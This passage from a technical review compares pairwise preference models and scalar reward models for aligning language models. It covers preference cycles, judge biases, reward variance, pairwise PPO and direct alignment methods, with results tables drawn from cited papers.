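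Cycles also can't explain the gains from a practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, which *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) re-implements. The method samples several responses, adds one from a stronger model, and has a language model rate them all. It then trains with DPO on pairs whose ratings differ by a wide margin. Each response has one rating, so the pairs for a prompt can't form a cycle. Over three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. GPT-4o wrote the stronger responses, rated the candidates and judged the final results, so part of this gain may reflect its own preferences. Tsai and colleagues add that the theory's guarantee of reaching an equilibrium doesn't apply to the practical version.

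In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) train each policy against a group of opponents and report better results than earlier Nash methods on instruction-following benchmarks. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the two-player game with a KL penalty to diffusion models, which many image generators use.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, question whether a policy should be optimized against a worst-case opponent. A Nash policy is optimized this way, which makes it more pessimistic than a policy trained on a reward. They propose starting from one response and repeatedly sampling another that people are likely to prefer to the current one.

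### Cycles in human preferences

How much this matters depends on how often cycles occur. Liu and colleagues considered every way to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses, and found that about 6% of these divisions produce a cycle. They treated all divisions as equally likely, but real people often agree that one response is better.

They also prove that with three or more labellers, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Their proof assumes that each labeller builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing the next response at random, in proportion to fixed weights. Under this assumption, the chance that a random person ranks response i above response j is

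λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ),

where λᵢ and λⱼ are the weights. This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of each weight as the score. A scalar reward model could therefore represent the whole population perfectly. The cycles appear because a small panel's majority can differ from the population's, so the theorem doesn't show that scalar scores fail to describe what people in general prefer.

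Noise alone can produce many cycles. If three responses are equally good and labellers choose at random, with one label for each pair, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, a rate of 25% even though no true cycle exists. Rankings like those collected for InstructGPT have the opposite problem, since a labeller who puts responses in order can't report a cycle. To detect a true cycle in a population, researchers need many independent labels for each of the three pairs.

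Evidence of this kind is scarce for language model responses. Papers on Nash learning usually cite experiments on human choice by May (1954) and Tversky (1969) instead.

Large disagreements between people are easier to find. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models to human answers to the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. Each model has its own scores. One ordering, which favours sparing children and pregnant women, accounted for 59% of the comparisons. Another, which favours sparing people of high status such as doctors and executives, accounted for 26%, and a third for 15%.

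Such disagreement doesn't necessarily create cycles. If everyone always followed their group's ordering, the 59% group would decide every pair, and its ordering has no cycles. But the fitted model allows less predictable choices, so cycles are still possible among pairs where the largest group has only a weak preference.

### Cycles in language-model judges

Language models can judge the same triple many times, so cycles in their preferences are easier to measure. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare three models' responses to each AlpacaEval instruction. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the verdicts.

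GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4.0% of instructions when the three models being compared differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's formed a cycle on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from random choices. The order in which it saw the responses affected at least one of its verdicts on more than 96% of instructions, so its cycles are weak evidence about the quality of the responses.

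Order bias doesn't explain every cycle, since GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles even on instructions where changing the order never changed its verdict. Asking it to reason before answering reduced the order bias but led to more cycles.

The cycles among the 20 models disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions, although a few appeared when they showed each pair of responses in only one random order. Smaller departures from the Bradley–Terry model remained even with both orders. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied, so each should have beaten Claude 3 Opus equally often, but their win rates against it were 72% and 68%.

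Chawla and colleagues found inconsistencies that sampling noise can't explain. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks, using several wordings and presenting each pair in both orders. They tested a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time, the preferences fail this test without forming a cycle. The models' preferences violated the condition more than any single set of scores with independent noise would allow, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

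Some of these patterns are plain errors. One task was to pick the more populous of two US cities, so there is a correct order. DeepSeek-R1 14B violated the condition in 5.7% of triples overall but in 13.8% of those that included Denver. The fitted mixture suggests that the model sometimes treats Denver as one of the three largest cities in the set and sometimes as one of the smallest. A pairwise preference model trained on such judgments could learn the whole error, while a scalar model would have to average it into one ranking.

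Researchers disagree about what to do with cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) treats them as defects and filters them out of the data used to train judges. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) calls pooled human judgments and language-model judges "routinely intransitive" and uses this as a reason to look beyond scalar rewards. "Routinely" overstates the rate for the stronger judge in Xu and colleagues' study, which was only occasionally intransitive.

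### When one score is close enough

Koriyama and Liang give a mathematical case for the scalar approximation. The log-odds of each preference equal the difference between two scores plus a remainder that no scores can reproduce. They prove that when the remainder is small, the Nash equilibrium is close to the ordinary RLHF solution, with a correction proportional to the remainder. The reward in the RLHF solution is each response's average advantage over responses from the reference policy.

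If the log-odds that people prefer A to B are 3 and the two scores differ by 2.8, the remainder is only 0.2. In the cycle with two-thirds majorities, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so the remainder is the entire preference and the approximation is useless.

Whether the remainder counts as small also depends on the KL penalty. Koriyama and Liang's formulas use β = 1. As in ordinary RLHF, only the ratio of the remainder to β matters, so a remainder of 0.2 at β = 0.05 has the same effect as a remainder of 4 at β = 1, and the proof no longer guarantees that the two solutions are close.

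Xu and colleagues' results support the approximation for ranking whole models. They compared each of the 20 models with all the others and fitted one Bradley–Terry score per model. Although the judge's verdicts contained cycles, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 96.4% with human rankings, compared with 95.0% for the usual method of comparing every model with one fixed opponent.

Single responses are a harder case, because training gradually replaces bad responses with good ones that are more alike. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles about twice as often among similar models as among clearly different ones. If the responses are nearly tied, choosing the wrong one does little harm. The harm is greater when large groups want different things, as in the three-type example, because a score can then favour a response even though most people prefer another. A mixture of several scalar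 models, like the one Chawla and colleagues fitted, can represent such groups without a pairwise judge. It also keeps the information about who disagrees with whom, which pooling everyone's preferences removes.

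## Which design judges pairs more accurately

A pairwise preference model can represent more patterns of preference than a scalar reward model, including cycles in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. This doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, because it has more to learn from the same comparisons and most pairs of responses aren't part of a cycle. Only experiments can show whether a model compares two responses more accurately when it processes them together.

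### What a fair test needs

For a fair test, both designs should start from the same base model and learn from the same comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues add that the labels have to be good enough to reveal a difference between the designs. They cite earlier work in which Llama 3 70B, trained on any of three older open datasets, scored no more than 60% on a set of hard chat pairs where guessing gives 50%. The same model scored above 80% after training on HelpSteer2.

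A pairwise judge's measured accuracy also depends on how testers handle the order of the responses. They can show each pair in one order, require the right verdict in both orders, or average the probabilities from the two orders and score the resulting verdict. Requiring the right verdict in both orders is much stricter. Under that rule, a pairwise judge that guesses independently each time is right 25% of the time, while a scalar model with random scores is right 50% of the time.

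A benchmark's labels can also favour one judge. Wang and colleagues' best model trailed a rival by 5.7 points on the hard chat category of RewardBench, a popular test with about 3,000 pairs. The gap was at most 2.2 points on the parts where people had chosen the better response, but 11 to 19 points where GPT-4 had chosen it, probably because the rival's training data included GPT-4's judgments.

### Results with matched training data

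In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained both designs from the same base models on the same mixture of open datasets. Their pairwise model takes the prompt and both responses, labelled A and B, and outputs the probability that the next token is "A". They shuffled the order of the responses during training.

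*HelpSteer2-Preference* contains a similar test that points the other way. Besides the pairwise model that learned to write out the annotators' reasons, Wang and colleagues trained one only to name the better response. The table compares it with their plain Bradley–Terry model, along with Ye and colleagues' results. All figures are percentages on RewardBench:

| Base model | Design | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
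|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B (Ye and colleagues) | Scalar | 95.0 | 40.8 | 81.2 | 74.2 |
| | Pairwise | 96.0 | 40.5 | 82.8 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (Ye and colleagues) | Scalar | 99.4 | 65.0 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| | Pairwise | 98.9 | 65.2 | 89.5 | 94.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Wang and colleagues) | Scalar | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| | Pairwise | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |

Accuracy on chat and hard chat barely depends on the design, and the pairwise models do slightly better on safety. The large differences are all in reasoning, which covers mathematics and code. The pairwise model scores 7.0 points higher than the scalar model on reasoning with Llama 3 8B, but 7.0 points lower with Llama 3.1 70B.

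Better tuning doesn't explain the pairwise model's gain in Ye and colleagues' comparison. They spent more than 2,000 GPU-hours choosing the data mixture and settings for the scalar model, then reused most of those choices for the pairwise model, so the comparison, if anything, favours the scalar model.

Wang and colleagues suspect that comparing two responses is harder than scoring one, since the model has to assess both and then decide which is better. Their training set was also small, with 6,766 general-purpose pairs, and their scalar model had little room left to improve on reasoning. The pairwise model scored 90.0% overall when trained on labels alone and 88.1% when also trained to write reasons, against 91.5% for the scalar model. They warn that a larger dataset, or more structured reasons, could change the result.

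The biggest matched test in terms of human labels comes from ByteDance, where Xu and colleagues trained both designs on 261,760 human comparisons. They tested them on an internal Chinese dataset similar to the training data, on new prompts from outside, and on RewardBench. The pairwise judge saw each pair in both orders:

| Test set | Pairwise, front order | Pairwise, back order | Pairwise, averaged | Scalar |
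|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training data | 68.3% | 68.4% | 69.5% | 65.8% |
| New prompts | 74.4% | 70.5% | 74.4% | 70.9% |
| RewardBench | 89.5% | 90.2% | 91.0% | Comparable |

Averaging the verdicts from the two orders beats the scalar model by 3.7 points on familiar data and 3.5 points on new prompts. On familiar data, a single reading gives most of that gain. On new prompts, the back order alone is slightly worse than the scalar model, and the two orders used separately average 72.5% accuracy, so more than half of the gain comes from combining them. Xu and colleagues compare the averaging to using an ensemble of models. An ensemble of two scalar models might also have improved accuracy, and it would be a fairer comparison for a judge that runs twice.

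A bigger problem with reading these results as evidence for comparison is that the two models also differ in their output. The ByteDance judge answers a question with "yes" or "no", while the scalar model it was tested against returns a number from a newly added layer. Ye and colleagues' experiment has the same problem. A better control would be a generative judge that reads one response at a time.

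*ReinDriveGen* (2026) avoids this confusion. Its judges choose the more realistic of two vehicle images from generated driving scenes. Both designs use the same frozen vision model, and neither produces text. The pairwise judge agreed with the preference labels on 95% of test pairs and the scalar judge on 91%. Seeing two items together can evidently help by itself, although this task is very different from judging two answers to a question.

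### Why reasoning might gain most

A ceiling effect doesn't fully explain Ye and colleagues' pattern. Their chat scores were already above 95%, but their hard chat scores were far lower and didn't improve either.

A more plausible explanation is that two solutions to the same problem give a judge information that neither gives alone. If they reach different final answers, at least one is wrong. If they agree up to the fifth step, the judge can concentrate on the later steps. A scalar model has to decide whether a solution is correct from that solution alone. Differences between two chat responses are often a matter of taste, and a second response doesn't reveal an error in the first.

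*To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) tests language models of various sizes as judges of reasoning, using a stronger model's verdicts as the correct labels. Small judges did little better than chance when they read one chain of reasoning at a time, but remained fairly reliable when they compared two. A model that can't check a proof may still be able to tell which of two proofs is weaker. The format mattered less for large judges.

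The generative format is another possible explanation. Ye and colleagues' training data contained little mathematics or code, so in those subjects the judge had to rely on the base model's existing knowledge. A judge that answers with an ordinary next token may keep more of that knowledge than one with a new scoring layer. In their survey, Liu and colleagues find that generative judges often do better on reasoning tasks than scalar judges built on the same base model, and that a model's skill as a generative judge correlates closely with its skill at mathematics and coding.

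Neither explanation accounts for the 70B result, where the pairwise judge did worse on reasoning even though it was generative. Generative judges also aren't always more accurate than scalar ones. The published results that Whitehouse and colleagues collected include two DeepSeek judges, each with 27 billion parameters and 237,000 training pairs. On questions with a correct answer, the scalar judge picked the right response 66.7% of the time and the generative judge 59.8%.

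### Judges that reason before they answer

Whitehouse and colleagues come closest to running the missing control experiment. Their pairwise judge and single-response judge both write out their reasoning, start from the same Llama models and are trained on the same 22,000 pairs. The single-response judge grades each response separately, so two responses can tie. The pairwise judge can change its verdict when the order of the responses changes, which is much like a tie because neither response wins in both orders.

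The table shows results on pairs of answers to questions in mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, where a program or answer key determines which answer is correct. The last column gives half credit for each tie. For the pairwise judges, it is the average accuracy over the two orders in which the answers can be presented, so a verdict that changes with the order gets half credit.

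| Judge | Right in both orders | Changed verdicts or ties | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, pairwise | 39.1% | 36.8% | 58.8% |
| 8B, pairwise, with consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| 8B, one response at a time | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| 70B, pairwise | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.6% |
| 70B, one response at a time | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude from the stricter measure that the single-response judge is better. At the smaller size, it leads by 10 to 15 points on that measure, but with half credit the difference nearly disappears. The consistency reward made the small pairwise judge more stable but no more accurate on average.

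On JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs, the single-response judge leads by about three to four points at 8 billion parameters under half-credit scoring, and the pairwise judge leads by about two points at 70 billion. With so few pairs, neither gap is strong evidence that one design is more accurate.

So when both judges can reason, comparing responses brings no clear gain in accuracy over scoring them separately, even on the kind of question where Ye and colleagues found the largest gain. Perhaps reasoning gives a judge something to compare a single response with, as a second response does for a judge that answers immediately. Whitehouse and colleagues observed that their judges in both formats learned to write their own reference answer and check responses against it.

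Some evidence also suggests that the format matters less than whether the judge reasons. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained judges with and without reasoning in both formats. In each format, policies exploited the non-reasoning judges much more crudely than the reasoning ones.

For judges of generated video, *WorldReasonBench* (2026) recommends comparing two candidates directly when they are close and grading videos individually when each one needs a score. But the better format can depend on the model. Gemini 3.1 graded single videos about as well as its competitors but fell more than ten points behind them when comparing pairs.

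Another option is to use comparisons only to train the judge. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on image and video generation, trains its judge partly on pairwise preferences to make it more sensitive to small differences, then has it score each output alone. One reason the paper gives is that a pairwise judge whose verdict changes with the order of the outputs would give the policy contradictory rewards for the same pair.

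### Comparisons or ratings as labels

The main experiment in *HelpSteer2-Preference* concerns a different choice. Rating regression models and Bradley–Terry models both read one response, so comparing them tests the labels and the loss rather than the value of reading two responses together. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B in several ways on the same prompts and responses, with these overall scores on RewardBench:

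| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Rating regression on helpfulness grades | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Regression first, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7% |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1% |

The plain Bradley–Terry model is the least accurate. Its labels record only which response was preferred, whereas the grades used for regression also reflect how much better it was. Giving strong preferences more weight in the loss narrows the gap with regression to 0.3 points, which is too small to matter on 3,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that choosing between Bradley–Terry and regression matters less than using all the information the annotators recorded.

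Training on the grades first and then the preferences gave the best results, so the two kinds of label seem to contain partly different information. This fits the finding that annotators often preferred one of two responses with equal grades. The last step, extrapolation, extends the change in weights from the regression model to the final one by about half. The resulting model ranked first among more than 140 on RewardBench in October 2024.

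A developer with grades can also fit the differences between them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study a loss for two responses to the same prompt with grades g₁ and g₂ and scores s₁ and s₂:

loss = ((s₁ − s₂) − (g₁ − g₂))².

Suppose each grade is the sum of a quality that the model can learn and an offset, specific to the prompt, that it can't. Ordinary regression penalizes the model for missing the offset, which distorts its estimate of quality. Regression on the difference between two grades for the same prompt avoids this because the offset cancels, as it does in the Bradley–Terry loss.

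This cancellation can also remove useful information. If nearly all the responses to each prompt share the feature that determines quality, the differences between them provide little information about that feature, and only grades from different prompts show how much it matters. Lee and colleagues prove that, for models whose score is a weighted sum of known features, neither loss is always better. In their simulation, regression on the grades themselves led to better choices when there were no prompt-specific numbers, but fitting differences became the better method as those numbers grew.

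They also ran a test on language model responses, sampling 1,000 for each of 1,000 prompts. They had three existing reward models grade the responses and trained small scorers on 800 of the prompts. They then measured how far each scorer's chosen response fell short of the best one available. With at least 64 graded responses per training prompt, fitting differences gave a smaller shortfall for all three sets of grades. With 512, the shortfall was 10% to 24% smaller.

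Human datasets rarely have more than a few responses per prompt, so this advantage may not carry over to them. *Poolwise* found a small gain in pair accuracy when it left prompt averages out of the loss, which also suggests that the advantage may not carry over.

### How comparing can magnify style

A judge that sees two responses together may focus on the wrong difference between them. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this using four open language models of 3 to 72 billion parameters as judges. Each judge either compared two responses in both orders, with the verdicts combined, or graded each response separately from 1 to 7.

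Each judge first evaluated two responses. Another model then rewrote the losing response in a more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering style, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged, including any errors. The judges switched their preference to the rewritten response about 35% of the time when they compared the pair directly, but only 9% of the time when they graded the responses separately. The three styles had almost the same effect, and larger models were no more resistant than small ones.

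A low flip rate doesn't show that a judge is accurate, because a judge that gives almost every response a 6 will rarely flip. To test accuracy, Tripathi and colleagues built a second set of prompts, each with three formatting rules that a program could check, and told the judges to consider only those rules. When the style of the responses was left unchanged, judges usually identified the response that followed the rules in both formats. When the researchers made the rule-breaking response more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that response broke only one or two rules, but the accuracy of grades hardly changed.

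When both responses followed all the rules, the judges gave them equal grades 85% to 93% of the time. When the judges compared the two directly, with a tie as an option, they chose a tie only 2% to 7% of the time. This suggests that the bias arises because a judge predisposed to pick a winner relies on style, the only difference left when two responses are equally good by the stated criterion.

The finding is limited because the judges had instructions but no training on preferences, and because a broken formatting rule is easier to notice than a flaw in an argument. Switching to a scalar reward model would not necessarily help, since most scalar models learn from comparisons. If a confident tone misled the person or model that made those comparisons, the scalar model will also give confident responses higher scores.

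Showing more responses at once adds another source of error. Tripathi and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B to rank three responses and then replaced one of them. The model reversed its ranking of the other two in 7% of cases when the replaced response came last in the list and in 13.5% when it came first.

### Why the more accurate judge may not train better

A judge gets the same pair accuracy whether it gives the better response a 51% or a 99% chance of winning. Calibration measures whether responses with a predicted 70% chance of winning win 70% of the time. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found that reward models with higher benchmark accuracy are usually better calibrated.

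The size of the differences between rewards also matters for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the variance of rewards across a policy's responses to one prompt. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two random responses, so adding the same constant to every reward for that prompt doesn't change it.

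Suppose one reward model gives three equally likely responses 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. Their accuracy is identical. But the differences in the second are 40 times smaller, so its push on the policy is 40 times weaker and the variance is 1,600 times lower. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

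1 / (variance)^(1/3).

In the example, this minimum time is about 12 times as long for the second model. They also prove, for a simplified policy that stores a separate number for each response, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly. Training is fast with the inaccurate model because it gives one good response a far higher reward than everything else.

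A larger learning rate would fix the problem in the example, and so would dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The models then differ in how well they separate the responses that this particular policy is likely to write. A model can spread its scores widely over bad responses that the policy never produces, yet give similar scores to the likely ones.

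In their main experiment, the reward model ArmoRM stood in for human judgment. They trained five reward models on its preferences, with different shares of the training pairs written by the policy itself. They also made a perfectly accurate but nearly flat reward by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. The table leaves out two intermediate models:

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
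|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers then trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters on each reward, using RLOO. Training on the squeezed reward raised the true score, as measured by ArmoRM, much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one learned model worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. After one epoch, the gain in true score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and a negative correlation with accuracy. The negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models, because it rests on only six rewards, one of which the researchers had deliberately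 made perfectly accurate but with little variance.

Accuracy still matters over longer training, where policies that learned from imperfect models stopped improving sooner and some got worse. Accurate models also tended to reach a given true score with a smaller KL divergence. In tests of four public reward models on several policies, training with the highest-variance model increased that model's reward the most, but the model was too inaccurate for the true score to rise with it. The best reward model also differed between policies, so a single leaderboard can't show which is best for each. These results don't apply to best-of-n sampling, where a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice.

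Razin and colleagues tested only scalar reward models, but their argument extends to pairwise judges, where the reward variance depends on how a developer turns verdicts into rewards. If each response is compared with a weak anchor, all the good responses get nearly the same reward, however accurate the judge. If rewards are instead win rates within a group, then without ties or cycles, ten responses always get rewards evenly spaced from 0 to 1, even when they are nearly equal and their order is mostly noise.

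## Which design trains better policies

The most direct test of a judge is the quality of the policy it trains. An ideal experiment would train two policies from the same starting model with the same algorithm. Their judges would be trained on the same human comparisons and would differ only in whether they take one response or two as input.

Few experiments come close to isolating the effect of replacing a scalar reward model with a pairwise preference model. P3O changed the policy update but kept a scalar reward model, and the Nash-MD experiment didn't match the KL divergences of the policies it compared. The INPO experiments compared the two types of model under the same algorithm. Policies trained with the preference model scored 0.2 to 5.4 points higher, depending on the algorithm and the benchmark.

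### ByteDance's pairwise PPO

The largest comparison comes from ByteDance, where Xu and colleagues trained an in-house model with 70 billion parameters using either ordinary PPO or their own pairwise version. In pairwise PPO, the reward is the probability, averaged over both orders, that a new response beats an anchor response, so the policy maximizes

P(response beats anchor) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

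Like Fu and colleagues' sigmoid reward, this reward flattens when a response is judged much better or much worse than the anchor. Xu and colleagues argue that this shifts training toward prompts where the policy and the anchor are closely matched, and reduces what the policy can gain by exploiting the judge on prompts where it already wins. They also prove that an upper bound on the KL divergence of each update falls as the average squared advantage falls, so smaller differences in reward limit how far each update can move the policy.

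They set β to only 0.001, reasoning that their judge was robust enough for the policy to move far from the reference. A KL divergence of 100 then reduces the reward by 0.1, a tenth of the difference between certain defeat and certain victory. The penalty was therefore weak even though the reward was bounded. It is unclear from the paper whether the baseline used the same β. If it did, the penalty was probably even weaker relative to the baseline's unbounded scores.

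The internal tests cover seven abilities, including reasoning, coding and long texts. The public ones include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), KOR-Bench (reasoning that depends little on prior knowledge) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). Some of the results were:

| Test | Ordinary PPO | Pairwise PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests, overall | 50.9 | 52.3 | +1.4 |
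| KOR-Bench | 50.2 | 54.2 | +4.0 |
| GPQA | 52.1 | 55.1 | +3.0 |
| IFEval | 84.3 | 86.7 | +2.4 |
| MATH | 82.5 | 82.9 | +0.4 |
| BBH | 90.5 | 90.0 | −0.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 47.4 | 45.9 | −1.5 |

Pairwise PPO did better on six of the eight public tests and averaged about one point higher across all eight. Its internal coding score was 0.8 points higher, but its LiveCodeBench score was 1.5 points lower, so the effect on coding is unclear. The figures have no margins of error, and two runs of the same method can differ by this much.

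Even if the gain is real, it has several possible causes, because pairwise PPO differs from the baseline in at least five ways:

- The judge reads two responses instead of one.
- It answers "yes" or "no" in words, whereas the scalar model returns a number from an added layer.
- The reward is relative to an anchor, which cancels the prompt offset.
- The reward can't go above 1 or below 0.
- The value function reads the anchor as well as the prompt and the response.

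Xu and colleagues credit the better instruction following to the judge's greater accuracy, and the better reasoning to less exploitation of the judge. They didn't test either explanation separately. The most useful control would be a scalar reward model with the same anchor and a sigmoid, but they don't report training a policy with one. Fu and colleagues' results with such a reward suggest that an anchor and a sigmoid can help a lot without a pairwise judge.

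The value function may also have contributed. In a test on a smaller model, Xu and colleagues compared a value function that takes the anchor as input with one that doesn't. Including the anchor improved results in five of six categories by 2.3 to 3.1 points, more than the overall gain of pairwise PPO on the 70-billion-parameter model. They had worried that giving the value function information the policy lacks would push the policy in the wrong direction, but in principle a baseline that depends on the anchor adds no bias to the plain policy gradient, because the anchor is fixed before the policy writes its response.

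The test doesn't isolate the effect of the anchor's visibility, because the value function that couldn't read the anchor also had a different training target, which came from a scalar model that imitates the pairwise judge. Xu and colleagues attribute the worse results to errors in that imitation. A scalar model must predict each response's score without the direct comparison that the pairwise judge used.

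### Choosing the anchor

To produce the anchor, which they call the "ground truth", Xu and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt from the supervised model that was also the starting policy, then had a scalar reward model pick one. This avoids the cost of human-written answers and keeps the anchors similar to the responses the policy will write, but their pairwise method still depends on a scalar reward model.

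To find out how good the anchor should be, they trained the smaller model with eight kinds of anchor:

| Anchor | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 samples | 40.1 |
| One random sample | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Better anchors improved results up to the best of 30 samples, probably because a weak anchor soon loses nearly every comparison. Xu and colleagues think results worsened beyond 30 because the scalar model's highest scores became unreliable. If so, the over-optimization occurred when best-of-n sampling chose the anchors, rather than in the policy.

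Surprisingly, a random sample did worse as the anchor than the worst of five samples. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the anchor's stability. A random sample may be excellent for one prompt and poor for the next, so a win probability of 0.6 means something different each time. The worst of five is a lower but more consistent standard. If the samples' scores follow a bell curve, the worst and the best of five each vary only about two thirds as much as a single sample.

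The researchers also measured stability directly, as the variance of the anchors' win rates across prompts, and found that final performance fell as this variance rose. But the differences between neighbouring rows are small. The random anchor scored only 0.9 points lower overall than the worst of five, and it had the highest coding score of all eight anchors. Every best-of-n anchor beat both the random one and the worst of five, which is fairly good evidence that some selection helps, but the evidence that an n of 30 is better than 15 or 50 is weak.

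The choice of anchor changed the overall score by up to 2.5 points, so the result of comparing scalar and pairwise training can depend on how carefully the developers chose the anchor.

### Direct training on differences

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) finds a clear advantage for "pairwise" methods, but it uses the word in a different sense from the one in this debate. The paper compares eight methods, including DPO, that train the policy on comparisons without a separate judge. It calls four of them (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) pairwise because their loss depends only on the difference between the scores that the policy implicitly gives the chosen and rejected responses. It calls the other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) pointwise because their loss has one term that pushes the chosen response's score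 up and another that pushes the rejected response's score down.

An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model is also pairwise by this definition, since its loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. The study therefore tests the value of training on differences between responses to the same prompt, and provides no evidence on whether a judge should read two responses together.

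The study's main strength is its careful tuning. Published versions of these methods differ in whether they include supervised fine-tuning and a β parameter, so the researchers trained all eight with the same two-stage procedure. For most methods, they tried at least six values of β and three or four learning rates. Adding a tuned β to ASFT raised its AlpacaEval win rate by 8.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, more than the final gap between the two groups.

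The table shows the range of results within each group, after tuning:

| Model and task | Measure | Loss on the difference | Separate terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, summaries | Win rate | 90.2–91.6% | 87.2–92.6% |
| Llama 3B, chat | AlpacaEval | 10.6–11.4% | 10.3–10.6% |
| Llama 8B, chat | AlpacaEval | 26.8–28.3% | 20.8–23.2% |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics | Average accuracy | 28.9–30.2% | 28.4–29.4% |
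| Qwen 14B, mathematics | Average accuracy | 31.5–32.8% | 30.8–31.0% |

With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, every method in the first group beat every method in the second. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, this one gave the largest gap, which would happen by chance about 1.4% of the time. The groups separated in the same way with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. With the 3-billion-parameter model, they separated little or not at all on summaries and on the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score, though the first group led on some other chat measures.

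The cleanest evidence comes from tests of two further definitions of the policy's implicit score. For each definition, the tests changed only whether the loss used the difference or separate terms. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the difference raised average mathematics accuracy from 29.2% to 31.6% for one definition and from 27.5% to 28.4% for the other.

### Capacity spent on the prompt offset

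Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the gap by the prompt offset. Take a method with separate terms whose loss is

−log σ(r(chosen)) − log σ(−r(rejected)).

Suppose the chosen response scores 5 and the rejected one scores 3. The loss pushes the chosen score up with a strength of 0.007 and the rejected score down with a strength of 0.95, so it mainly lowers the scores for this prompt, even though the responses are already in the right order. If the scores are 1 and −1, the two pushes are equal, at 0.27 each. With a loss on the difference, both pushes have a strength of 0.12 in either case, because the gap is always 2.

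Separate terms therefore make the model learn the right level for each prompt as well as the right order. The researchers suggest that learning the level takes up capacity the model could have used for harder comparisons. The model has enough capacity for both on an easy task and can't do much of either on a very hard one, so the gap should be widest on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

One experiment tested this on a tiny neural network that scored pairs of numbers, with and without an artificial offset added to half the prompts. Without the offset, both kinds of loss gave the same accuracy. With it, separate terms removed more of the offset from the learned scores but ranked the pairs less accurately, especially when the network had three hidden units. With more than four hidden units, the accuracy gap disappeared. *Poolwise* offers some independent support, since a reward model there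 also ranked pairs slightly better when its loss left out the average for each prompt.

The explanation fits the language model results less well. The researchers classify summaries as easy for the 3-billion-parameter model and chat as too hard, but they do so after seeing that both gaps were small. A real test would require predicting where the gap closes before measuring it. The 8-billion-parameter models trained on differences did keep more variation between prompts in their implicit scores, as they should if the explanation is right, but results for the smaller models were mixed.

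The study also used only fixed datasets, and Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not carry over to training in which the policy keeps generating new responses.

### Comparisons inside a group

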